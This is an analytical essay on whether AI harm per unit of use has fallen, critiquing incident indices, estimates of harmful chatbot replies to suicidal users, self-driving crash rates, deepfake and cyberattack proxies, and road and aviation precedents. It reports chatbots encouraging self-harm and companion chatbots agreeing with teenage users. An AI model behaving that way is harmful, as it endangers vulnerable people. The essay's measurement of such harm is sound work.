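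### When losses grow more slowly than use

New users may have less to lose than the first ones. Suppose the first 1,000 customers each have $50,000 at stake and the next 9,000 each have $5,000. The number of customers grows tenfold, but the total at stake grows only from $50 million to $95 million, a factor of 1.9. Later users may instead have more at stake, since hobbyists often try a technology before banks and hospitals do. Losses would then grow faster than the number of users.

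Heavier use can also help developers find faults sooner. Suppose a fault causes 100 failures a day, the developer notices it after 200 failures, and a fix takes one more day. The fault then lasts three days and causes 300 failures. With ten times the use, there are 1,000 failures a day, and the developer notices after about five hours. The fault then lasts 1.2 days and causes 1,200 failures, which is four times as many instead of ten.

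A provider can correct a model for all its customers at once. Trout and colleagues consider such rapid patching an underappreciated advantage of AI, since it gives losses from hidden faults less time to accumulate. But it doesn't help with harm that users don't notice or report, and an update can also deliver a new fault to every customer, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

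## Has AI become safer per unit of use?

AI has probably become safer per unit of use in some applications, though the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Three published estimates compare growth in harm with growth in use, and the harm rate falls in all three. The first row of the table comes from Trout and colleagues and the other two from Mengesha and colleagues.

| What counts as harm | Period | Growth in harm | Growth in use | Final harm rate as a share of the first |
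| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents, lawsuits and moderation actions involving generative AI | 2023 to 2025 | 3.77-fold | 19.26-fold | 20% |
| American conversations in which a chatbot responded harmfully to a user with suicidal thoughts | 2024 to 2025 | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 55% |
| Reported crashes of self-driving cars in the United States | 2024 to 2025 | 1.9-fold | 3.3-fold | 58% |

The crash figures are the most trustworthy because companies have to report crashes. The first row depends on what journalists, plaintiffs and companies chose to make public, and the second includes a harm figure that was calculated rather than counted. Nobody has produced a usable rate for deepfakes or cyberattacks.

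### One ratio for all generative AI

Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They built one index of incidents and one of use, then divided the first by the second. Each index averages several yearly series, all scaled to equal 1 in 2023, so a series that triples by 2025 counts as 3 whatever its units.

The incident index has four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI or the most capable general-purpose models;
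- lawsuits about the same kinds of AI, of which a keyword search in a George Washington University database found 173 filed from 2023 to 2025;
- OpenAI's disclosures, which combine complaints received under the EU's Digital Services Act, moderation measures the company took on its own initiative, and its reports to the American centre for missing and exploited children;
- Anthropic's disclosures, which combine banned accounts and reports to the same centre.

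The usage index combines five measures: monthly users of Google's chatbot Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens, and business spending on APIs. Spending counts twice because the other four mostly reflect consumer use.

By 2025, the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to use had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 value. Taken at face value, this is evidence against simple rescaling, because multiplying the 2023 record by the growth in use would have predicted about five times as many incidents as the 2025 record contains. This bears on whether past losses are a lower bound on present risk.

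Trout and colleagues tested the result by removing one or two of the nine series at a time, in all 45 possible combinations. The ratio fell in 44 of them. Removing a single series left it between 11.2% and 30.9%. The exception came from removing both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' disclosures, and those contain very little data for 2023. The test helps rule out dependence on one odd series, but it can't detect a bias that most of the series share, because all 45 variants reuse the same data.

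The test also points to a problem with the averages. Removing one of four equally weighted numbers can raise their average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03, but Trout and colleagues report 5.94 when they remove the AI Incident Database. ChatGPT's weekly users have a sixth of the weight in the usage index, so removing them could raise it to 23.1 at most, but the paper reports 33.58.

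The likely reason is missing data. ChatGPT's messages, OpenAI's European disclosures and Anthropic's bans have no 2023 figures, and Anthropic made no reports to the children's centre that year, so these series can't start at 1 as the others do. How the calculation fills or skips these gaps seems to affect the result quite a lot, so 19.6% is much less precise than it looks.

Comparing two series at a time avoids most of this trouble. In 2025, the AI Incident Database's count per dollar of business spending on APIs was 8.7% of its starting level, and lawsuits per dollar were at 12.1% of theirs. Spending grew 25-fold, so dividing by it makes AI look safer than dividing by a slower-growing measure would. ChatGPT's weekly users grew 6.1-fold from January 2024 to December 2025, while the database's count slightly more than doubled. Incidents per user were therefore still down to about 36% of their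 starting level, so the fall in recorded incidents per unit of use doesn't depend on choosing a measure that grew as fast as spending.

The companies' disclosures are less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT's messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level. The change is hard to interpret because moderation figures rise when a company looks harder for violations, and banning an account may prevent harm. Trout and colleagues argue that including such figures makes their estimate of the decline conservative. That is plausible, but including them also means the index mixes harm with efforts to stop it.

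A one-off decision can also dominate these figures. OpenAI withdrew a feature that let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations, and the removed links would have made up over 80% of the own-initiative measures in its 2024 figures. Trout and colleagues sensibly excluded the links. Including them would have made this series more than five times as high for 2024, for reasons that have little to do with how often the model failed.

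### What if journalists stopped noticing?

The weakest step is the assumption that the share of harms that get recorded stayed roughly constant. The ratio is based on recorded incidents, so it falls when failures stop making the news, even if they are just as common as before. For the true harm rate to have stayed the same, the recorded share would have had to drop by about 80% in two years, for example from one harm in 10 to one in 51.

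A drop that large seems unlikely across all harms but quite possible for some. A lawyer citing cases invented by a chatbot was a novelty in 2023, but by 2025 a local newspaper might reasonably have skipped the story. Greater public interest in AI increases reporting, but Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs this effect. If they are right, their ratio exaggerates the improvement.

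Lawsuits depend less on novelty, but the index probably includes only a small share of them. It contains 173 cases over three years, whereas Trout and colleagues mention elsewhere that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025 alone. The two counts presumably define an AI lawsuit differently. The larger count grew 2.4-fold in a year, which is still well below the usage index's average growth of about 4.4-fold a year.

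The ratio has other limitations. Three yearly points are too few for a statistical test of the trend. The index mostly reflects consumer use, so it is a poor guide to agents working inside companies, where failures can stay private. The ratio also comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the AI insurer that employs Trout. An insurer benefits if AI looks insurable, although the company also warns in the same study that the largest losses are growing.

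That warning matters because the ratio measures the number of incidents, not their cost. If recorded incidents per unit of use fell about fivefold while the average incident became more than five times as expensive, recorded losses per unit of use would have risen. Trout and colleagues contrast an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit against Google, in which the solar company Wolf River Electric blames false claims in AI search results for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. A few striking cases are weak evidence about the average cost of an incident, but the index contains no evidence about it.

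### Chatbots and self-harm

A narrower question should have a clearer answer. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate how many of these conversations were harmful, they needed the share in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They based it on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compares successive models. With some simplifying assumptions, they put the share of undesired responses at 60% from January 2024 to July 2025, 20% in August and September 2025, and 8% from October, when OpenAI updated the model. Multiplying these shares by the number of conversations each month gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harm rate falls from 60% in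 2024 to about 33% in 2025.

However, the harm and exposure trends aren't independent. For 2024, the calculation multiplies 4 million conversations by 60% to get 2.4 million, then divides by the same 4 million, which gives the original 60%. For 2025, the number of conversations matters only because busier months get more weight. The falling rate is therefore an average of OpenAI's test results over time and provides no separate evidence that fewer users per conversation came to harm.

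Those test results also come from deliberately challenging conversations. Ordinary ones are probably easier, in which case 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary use, the 2024 figure would be 240,000. The trend would hold only if chatbots improved by about the same proportion in ordinary conversations as in difficult ones.

OpenAI's measured improvement depends on who judges the responses and what they compare. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, from The Decoder, reports that the share of suicide-related responses following OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91%, which roughly matches the fall in undesired responses from 20% to 8%. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports that independent clinicians found 52% fewer problematic answers than with the earlier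 model, GPT-4o. A 52% reduction from 60% would leave about 29%, not 8%.

Another assumption is that every chatbot improved when ChatGPT did. OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so this assumption applies to a growing part of the total. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. Chatbots like these are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, so OpenAI's rates may be a poor guide to theirs.

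The next table varies these assumptions for 2025. It keeps the 12 million conversations and the 60% rate until July, and assumes that use grew steadily through the year and that ChatGPT handled 60% of conversations from August.

| What happened from August 2025 | Harmful conversations in 2025 | Average harm rate in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every chatbot improved at OpenAI's rates, as the paper assumes | 4.0 million | 33% |
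| Every chatbot improved by the clinicians' 52% | 5.1 million | 43% |
| ChatGPT improved at OpenAI's rates and the others stayed at 60% | 5.3 million | 44% |
| No chatbot improved | 7.2 million | 60% |

The rate falls in the first three cases, so the direction is fairly believable, but the size of the fall is not. There is further doubt because a test would miss some of the most important cases if it left out long conversations or users who return in a new one. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep safeguards reliable in both situations.

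Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty and model it with a classifier that repeatedly draws random values for harm and exposure in each year, using an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. The classifier gives 58.6% weight to a falling harm rate with rising use, 9.8% to a rising harm rate with rising use, and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

The 58.6% is lower than the share of draws in which the rate falls because the classifier penalizes uncertainty. With the paper's inputs, the rate falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws and rises by more than that in about 14%. The classifier uses the difference between those shares, about 69%, as the total weight for a clear trend and splits it in proportion to how often each trend occurred. Falling rates get about 59 percentage points and rising rates about 10. The remaining weight is counted as unclassifiable.

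The draws also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, but if the researchers overestimated conversations by half in one year, they also overestimated harm by half, so the error cancels out of the rate. Correcting this would raise the classifier's confidence that the rate fell. That confidence would rest almost entirely on OpenAI's percentages, though, which are the part of the estimate that is hardest for outsiders to check.

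Dividing the AI Incident Database's raw count by use would have led to the opposite conclusion for this one harm, that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The researchers' search of the database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Conversations rose threefold, so the recorded rate per conversation doubled. Lawsuits and news coverage probably explain much of the rise in entries, since several of those from 2025 describe safety tests or general warnings rather than individual users.

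### Self-driving cars

For self-driving cars, Mengesha and colleagues used the crashes that companies must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. There were 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Most involved property damage, not injury. Dividing by their mileage estimates of 57 million and 187 million gives 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The classifier assigns a weight of 91% to the crash rate falling as use rises.

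The weakest part is the mileage for 2025. The researchers scaled up Waymo's total using its share of the industry, which they estimated by averaging its 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. The crash share is a questionable guide to mileage, because a company that crashes less often per mile than its competitors has a smaller share of crashes than of miles. Using 68% alone would give about 7.5 crashes per million miles in 2025, and 49% alone about 4.4. Both are below 9.4, so the finding of a fall holds with either figure.

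Crash reports also include very minor events, and more than one report can describe the same crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined 736 crashes on public roads with automation engaged. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that only 22% were likely serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. This rate and the rate of 5.4 can both be correct because they cover different kinds of crash.

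### California's two records

Incident databases can be checked against mandatory reports in California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with entries about self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database, month by month from January 2019 to February 2025.

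The two records had a correlation of 0.123, so each accounts for about 1.5% of the monthly variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month delay in media reports raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also assigned each month in each record to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The media record did not show shifts that appeared in the mandatory one, including a shift in mid-2023 that probably reflects the suspension of Cruise, then one of the main robotaxi companies.

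This is a serious problem for any rate that uses the database as its numerator, including part of the index by Trout and colleagues. The correlation of 0.123 slightly exaggerates the problem, because the database never held more than four of these incidents in a month and held none in more than half of the months. With so few events, chance alone would keep the monthly correlation low even if journalists reported a steady fraction of crashes. Yearly totals might agree better.

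Abraham and colleagues then compared incidents with mileage from December 2020 to November 2024. Monthly incidents were essentially flat, while incidents per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. But the p-value was 0.274, so if the rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time. The researchers interpret the pattern as growth in driving without growth in risk, which fits the data, but a constant crash rate would also fit.

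The numerator again appears to be the media record, which adds noise to the result. Dividing the mandatory collision reports by the mandatory mileage reports would better test whether the cars had improved.

### Waymo's current results

Waymo publishes far more than most AI companies, including files that let outsiders reproduce its analysis. It counts miles driven with no human driver and compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Through March 2026, Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. EV Wire reports more than 220 million miles driven and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

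The 94% reduction corresponds to 47 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. One more Waymo crash would have lowered the reduction to 92%. The comparisons for airbags and for all injuries involve more crashes, so a single crash would change them less.

These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but they give little evidence on whether the cars are improving. In its previous update, at about 170 million miles, Waymo reported almost the same reductions, with 92% for serious injuries, 83% for airbag deployments and 82% for all injuries. However, the totals are cumulative, and about three quarters of the miles in the new figures were already in the old ones, so a recent change for better or worse would hardly show.

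Older releases allow a rough comparison over a longer period. The earliest rates in the table come from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*, and the rest come from a later, but not current, copy of Waymo's data page.

| Release and area | Injury crashes per million miles | Airbag crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier, Phoenix and San Francisco together | 0.82 | 0.23 |
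| Later, Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Later, San Francisco | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Later, all four cities | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Later, human drivers in all four cities | 3.97 | 1.66 |

The injury rate seems to have fallen slightly, but that depends on how the miles were divided between the two original cities. The airbag rate in each city was higher than the earlier combined rate, so a change in how the miles were divided can't explain the rise. Chance might explain it, since the earlier rate was only one airbag crash every 4.35 million miles, and a few extra crashes would raise it noticeably.

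Changes in method are another possible explanation. Waymo (2025) states in its release notes that both the data and the methods on its data page change between releases. The injury rate for human drivers was 2.92 in the earlier release and 3.97 in the later one, even though the two added cities, Los Angeles and Austin, have rates below 3.97. If an analyst compares only the percentage reductions, a change in the estimated rate for human drivers can look like a change in Waymo's safety.

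Self-driving cars differ from most of the other cases because a robotaxi trip often replaces one with a human driver, so more exposure to AI can mean fewer crashes in total. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The estimate assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same distance. If some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, the benefit is smaller.

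### Deepfakes measured in GitHub stars

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, as a proxy. A star is a bookmark that a user adds to a project. The researchers added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects and let each star lose half its weight every 24 months, assuming that people gradually stop using old tools.

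They combined this measure with 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, recorded from March 2017 to September 2025. A statistical model predicted the monthly number of incidents from the stars and from Google searches for "deepfake". They then looked for lasting shifts in the difference between actual and predicted incidents. The difference was below its long-run average for five years, then jumped in March 2022 and stayed at 0.43 standard deviations above average for the remaining 43 months. The raw count of incidents didn't surge until 2023.

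Taken literally, this means the harm rate rose and never came back down. The finding held when the researchers changed the half-life to 6 or 12 months and varied several other settings. But these versions all used stars, which are a doubtful measure of exposure. A programmer can star a project without making a deepfake, and one user can make thousands. People who make deepfakes with a commercial app may never visit GitHub. If such apps spread faster than interest in the eight projects, incidents would rise relative to stars even if the harm per deepfake stayed the same.

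Labelling the later period also involved judgement. Under the paper's six-phase rules, it counts as "endemic mitigated", because the level was only moderately high and was slowly falling. Abraham and colleagues call it "endemic unmitigated" in their main discussion, arguing that no outside intervention had demonstrably reduced the risk. That view about policy may be true, but it adds no evidence about the rate.

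Mengesha and colleagues lean towards the opposite view on a related harm, investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.5, from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion, so the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,000. They suspect that scam attempts grew faster than complaints and losses, which would mean that a smaller share succeeded, but nobody counts the attempts.

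The number of victims is nearly as uncertain. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, and 2025 was the first year the FBI's report had a section on AI. Many victims would not know whether a voice or video was synthetic. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Multiplying complaints by 20 corrects for this only if that share hasn't changed since the surveys, the last of which dates from 2017.

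### Cyberattacks that nobody can count

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to estimate how many large financial firms suffer data breaches from cyberattacks that use AI. They used annual reports by the telecommunications company Verizon to compare the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. Recorded breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while those in the financial sector as a whole rose from 927 to 1,300.

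Neither trend is reliable for large firms. Verizon's contributors change from year to year, and most of the sector's breaches (648 in the first year and 892 in the second) involved firms of unknown size. If only a tenth of the 892 were at large firms, the second year's total for large firms would be almost 140 instead of 50.

The exposure is even harder to find, because it should include failed attacks. About 87% of the recorded incidents at large firms in the first year were confirmed breaches, and 96% in the second. These shares are probably high because firms deal with failed attacks internally and Verizon's contributors hear mainly about the successful ones, not because nearly every attack on a large bank succeeds. The researchers could estimate that 1,500 to 2,500 large financial firms exist worldwide, but that number hardly changes when attackers become ten times as active.

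Verizon's figures also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve AI in some way, and they classified neither harm nor exposure. That assumption makes the question answerable in principle, but the answer would be about cyberattacks in general rather than AI.

Documented cases of wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match were also too few to estimate a trend. The American Civil Liberties Union had recorded just two a year from 2022 to 2024. For cyberattacks, Mengesha and colleagues think government authorities may already hold enough information to calculate the rate, because financial firms have to disclose many incidents and breaches to them.

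## Are past AI losses a lower bound on present risk?

The losses in today's incident databases are probably a lower bound on the losses AI failures now cause in an average year, because AI use has grown so much since those incidents. Multiplying the recorded losses by the growth in use gives a much higher figure. Whether that figure is still a lower bound depends mainly on how much of the harm went unrecorded.

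People use AI more now than when the recorded losses happened, so those losses can be scaled up by the growth in use to estimate present ones. The estimate omits the many losses that never reached a database, and it understates present use because published figures are always some months old. It is therefore a lower bound if AI has not become much safer per unit of use, but in some applications it probably has.

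### How old are the figures on use?

If use grows by a factor of *g* a year, a figure that is *t* years old is too low by a factor of *g*^*t*. Trout and colleagues' usage index grew 19.26-fold from 2023 to 2025, or about 4.4-fold a year. At that rate, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about 2.1. If use grew by 5% a year, the same figure would be off by about 2.5%, an error few analysts would correct.

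The table gives this factor for three growth rates. The first row uses 6.5% a year, the midpoint of a 1997 forecast for airline traffic. Pierre Jeanniot, then head of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), predicted growth of 6–7% a year, FlightGlobal reported. The last column is for annual totals. A total for 2025 reflects, on average, the middle of that year, 15 months before October 2026.

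| Measure | Growth per year | Error after 3 months | Error after 6 months | Error after 15 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline traffic, as predicted in 1997 | 6.5% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| ChatGPT weekly users, 2024 to 2025 | 2.6-fold | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Usage index, 2023 to 2025 | 4.4-fold | 1.4 | 2.1 | 6.4 |

The 6.4 figure assumes that growth continued at the same pace through 2026. Trout and colleagues expected business spending on AI to accelerate that year, but growth in user numbers will have to slow soon. If ChatGPT's user count kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 5.7 billion weekly users by the end of 2027.

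Incidents can also be reported late. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days. If miles driven grow 3.3-fold a year, as they did from 2024 to 2025, the cars are driving about 1.7 times as much by the time of the average report as they were at the time of the crash. Scaling from the report date instead of the crash date therefore gives a scale factor that is too small. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 has been one day, so the choice of date hardly matters.

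The harm rate also goes out of date. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars and 45 for aircraft. If systems improve with each cycle, an old harm rate makes a rescaled loss too high. This can offset the error from an old figure for use, which makes the loss too low, so correcting only the figure for use could make the estimate worse.

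### Two conditions for a lower bound

The four factors behind a recorded loss make it possible to work out exactly when a past record is a lower bound. The two quantities to compare are

recorded loss then = recorded share × exposure then × harm rate then × severity then

expected loss now = exposure now × harm rate now × severity now

The recorded share appears only in the first line because the aim is to estimate the actual loss now, whether or not anyone records it. The raw record is a lower bound if the first quantity is no larger than the second. Dividing both by exposure, harm rate and severity then leaves the condition

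recorded share ≤ scale factor × change in harm rate × change in severity

Each change is the value now divided by the value then, so a harm rate that has halved has a change of 0.5.

The rescaled record already includes the scale factor, so it appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

recorded share ≤ change in harm rate × change in severity

Rescaling already accounts for growth in use, so that growth is no further reason to think present risk exceeds the rescaled losses. Present risk would exceed them only if some past losses went unrecorded, or if failures have become more frequent per use or more expensive.

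For example, suppose AI failures cost $1 million in some past year. Since then, use has grown tenfold and the harm rate has fallen by three quarters, with no change in severity, so failures now cost $2.5 million a year. If the record includes 10% of the past losses, or $100,000, rescaling gives $1 million, which is still a lower bound. If it includes 40%, or $400,000, the result is $4 million, which is too high. The raw record is a lower bound in both cases.

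### How AI's record fares

Scaling by the usage index predicts 19.26 times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023, about five times the 3.77-fold rise in the incident index that Trout and colleagues built. If the recorded share of harm and the severity of incidents stayed constant, the raw record is easily a lower bound on present risk, because it only requires a recorded share of at most 3.77, and a share can't normally exceed one. The rescaled record is a lower bound only if databases and other sources captured less than about 20% of the harm in 2023.

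If the share of incidents that are recorded has changed, the 20% threshold applies to the share in 2025. Suppose 100 incidents were recorded in 2023. Rescaling would predict 1,926 incidents for 2025, and 377 would be recorded that year. The prediction is too low if the true number is above 1,926, which means that less than 20% of incidents in 2025 were recorded. This holds whatever the recorded share was in 2023. If underreporting has grown, as Trout and colleagues suspect, the rescaled record is more likely to be a lower bound.

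The threshold also depends on the exposure measure. Scaling the AI Incident Database's count by business spending on AI gives a lower bound only if the recorded share is below 8.7%, while scaling by weekly ChatGPT users requires only a share below about 36%. This is because entries per unit of use had fallen to those levels on each measure.

For most everyday failures, databases probably record fewer than 20% of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass before it enters a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, keep a record and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If 60% of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, fewer than 5% would pass all six. For 20% to pass all six, an average of about 76% would have to pass each stage.

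Dollar losses are a harder case because expensive failures attract more attention. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, 990 costing $1,000 each and ten costing $1 million each. If the record includes 1% of the cheap ones and eight of the expensive ones, it holds about 1.8% of the failures but 73% of the losses. With a threshold of 20%, the rescaled count of failures would be a lower bound, but the rescaled loss would not.

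If AI failures have become more severe, the rescaled loss could be a lower bound even at a higher recorded share. Trout and colleagues expect that some wrongful-death lawsuits over AI could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. If the average failure cost twice as much in 2025 as in 2023, the rescaled loss would be a lower bound at a recorded share of up to 39%. If it cost five times as much, the rescaled loss would be a lower bound at almost any recorded share. But nobody has measured the change in average cost.

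The next table applies the same test to the narrower harms for which Mengesha and colleagues estimated both harm and use. All the records are from 2024.

| Record | Growth in use | Rescaled to 2025 | Figure for 2025 | Is the rescaled record a lower bound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 million harmful chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm (estimate) | 3-fold | 7.2 million | 4 million (estimate) | No |
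| 2 entries about such conversations in the AI Incident Database | 3-fold | 6 | 4 million (estimate) | Yes |
| 537 reports of self-driving car crashes | 3.3-fold | About 1,760 | 1,021 reports | Only if companies reported less than 58% of crashes in 2025 |

The first row is not a lower bound because 2.4 million is an estimate of all harmful conversations, recorded or not. There is therefore no unrecorded harm to offset the fall in the harm rate. Even if OpenAI's test results exaggerate the improvement, the rescaled figure is still too high unless chatbots became worse.

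The second row passes, but a lower bound of six is useless when the estimate is in the millions. An analyst can make the figure more useful by correcting for unrecorded harm before rescaling, but this removes the margin that made it a lower bound. The result should then count as a central estimate, which could be too high or too low.

Companies have to report self-driving car crashes, so the recorded share is probably well above 58% and the rescaled figure is too high. The raw record of 537 was still below the number of crashes in 2025.

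### A century of road deaths

Older technologies have much longer records than AI, and American road deaths are an especially good test of whether past losses are a lower bound on present risk. The official count includes almost every road death, and severity doesn't change because the unit is a death. The raw record is therefore a lower bound if total deaths have risen. Rescaling the record to today's mileage also gives a lower bound if deaths per mile have risen.

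The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has figures for every year since 1900. The table compares pairs of years from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

| Years | Growth in miles driven | Deaths in first year | Rescaled to later year | Actual deaths in later year | Raw record a lower bound? | Rescaled record a lower bound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1904 to 1909 | 3.45-fold | 172 | 594 | 1,174 | Yes | Yes |
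| 1921 to 2024 | 59.9-fold | 13,253 | 793,000 | 39,254 | Yes | No |
| 1961 to 1966 | 1.26-fold | 36,285 | 45,600 | 50,894 | Yes | Yes |
| 1972 to 2024 | 2.61-fold | 55,600 | 145,000 | 39,254 | No | No |
| 2019 to 2020 | 0.89-fold | 36,355 | 32,400 | 39,007 | Yes | Yes |

Rescaling the road deaths of 1921 to the traffic of 2024 would have given a prediction of 793,000 deaths, about 20 times the actual number, because deaths per 100 million miles fell from 24.08 to 1.19. The raw 1921 figure of 13,253 was still a lower bound, because miles driven grew by a larger factor than the death rate fell.

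Even without rescaling, the number of US road deaths in 1972 is higher than the number in 2024, so it fails as a lower bound. Americans drove 2.6 times as far in 2024, but the death rate per mile had fallen by 73%. A small part of that fall may come from a change in definition, because FHWA has counted only deaths within 30 days of the crash since 1976. Unrescaled past losses are most reliable as a lower bound while use is growing quickly, and AI use will eventually stop growing this fast. After that, even a modest annual fall in the harm rate could push present losses below past ones.

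Harm rates can also rise. Between 1904 and 1909, deaths per mile driven nearly doubled, so rescaling the 1904 deaths to 1909 mileage would give only about half the actual number. FHWA gives mileage for those years only to the nearest 10 million, so the figures are presumably rough, but the rise is large. Faster cars and inexperienced drivers are plausible reasons. The rate rose again in the early 1960s and in 2020, when traffic deaths increased even though people drove 11% less. AI's harm rate could also rise if companies give agents more permissions faster than they make them reliable.

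Road deaths per mile took 50 years, from 1921 to 1971, to fall to a fifth of their initial level. Recorded AI incidents per unit of use fell that far in two years. A fall that fast is possible because AI agents improve in shorter cycles than cars do. Using the cycle lengths from Trout and colleagues, 50 years is five cycles for cars, and two years is three cycles for AI agents. Some of the fall in recorded incidents could also come from journalists losing interest in routine failures.

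Anaesthesia is another case in which the raw record is probably not a lower bound on present risk. According to Trout and colleagues, the risk of death fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Unless doctors were giving ten times as many anaesthetics by then, fewer patients died. Whether severity also fell depends on how it is measured. Death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of malpractice claims to 32%, but the average payment per paid claim rose.

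Past losses probably also helped cause this improvement. Insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong and drew up safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. When people learn from past losses in this way, those losses become a worse guide to future ones.

### An airliner crash every week

In the 1990s, aviation experts applied the same kind of rescaling to air crashes. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Air Safety* describes how the accident rate for jet airliners improved for decades, then levelled out in the 1980s and 1990s. ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation* reports that American airlines expected traffic to double within 15 to 20 years. It was therefore reasonable to ask what would happen if traffic kept growing and the rate stayed the same.

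The aviation journalist Norris reported a 1997 projection by David Hinson, a former head of the US Federal Aviation Administration. If the accident rate stayed at its 1996 level of about one per million departures, growth in air traffic could bring a serious accident every week by 2015.

The arithmetic behind the forecast of a weekly crash roughly works. Los Angeles Times' *World Airlines Meet to Discuss Safety* gives IATA's count of 19 aircraft lost worldwide in 1996, 12 of them in accidents with deaths. At the same loss rate, reaching 52 a year would take 2.7 times as much traffic, which growth of 6.5% a year would produce by 2012. But the article links a weekly crash to a doubling of traffic by 2010, which would give only 38 losses a year, 24 of them with deaths. The weekly forecast seems to need either faster growth or a broader definition of a crash.

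The weekly crashes Hinson warned of never happened. Aviation Week's *Safety Tipping Point* later described the warning as a dilemma the industry had faced in the past. If departures grew as Hinson expected, the accident rate must have fallen below one per million departures, so rescaling the past record overestimated the number of later crashes.

Boeing had made a more moderate forecast a few years earlier. Time's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash* reports that the company expected fatal crashes in which the aircraft was lost to rise from about 13 a year in the 1980s to 20 to 25 a year by 2005. In 1992, the Boeing engineer Weener published a 15-year projection that assumed both growing traffic and an improving accident rate. Allowing for improvement makes a forecast more realistic, but it is no longer a lower bound, because it will be too high if safety improves faster than expected.

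These warnings may also have helped to prevent the crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?* (1991) argued that the airline industry could not survive the predicted crash record, and that knowing this would presumably push governments and engineers to reduce human error. A rescaled loss estimates what would happen if nothing improved, so it can be a good reason to act even if it turns out to be a bad prediction.

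Aviation had much more time to respond than AI companies have. If air traffic grows by 6.5% a year and the accident rate stays constant, crashes double in 11 years. AI use is growing 4.4-fold a year, so at a constant failure rate, failures would double in less than six months. To keep the total from rising, developers would have to reduce the harm rate by 77% every year. Recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 56% a year from 2023 to 2025, so the number of recorded incidents still nearly doubled each year.

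### Failures that have not happened yet

If the record contains no failures of a certain kind, multiplying by any scale factor still gives zero. Abraham and colleagues categorize such harms as "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn that this category reflects the limits of detection and reporting and does not guarantee that no harm has occurred.

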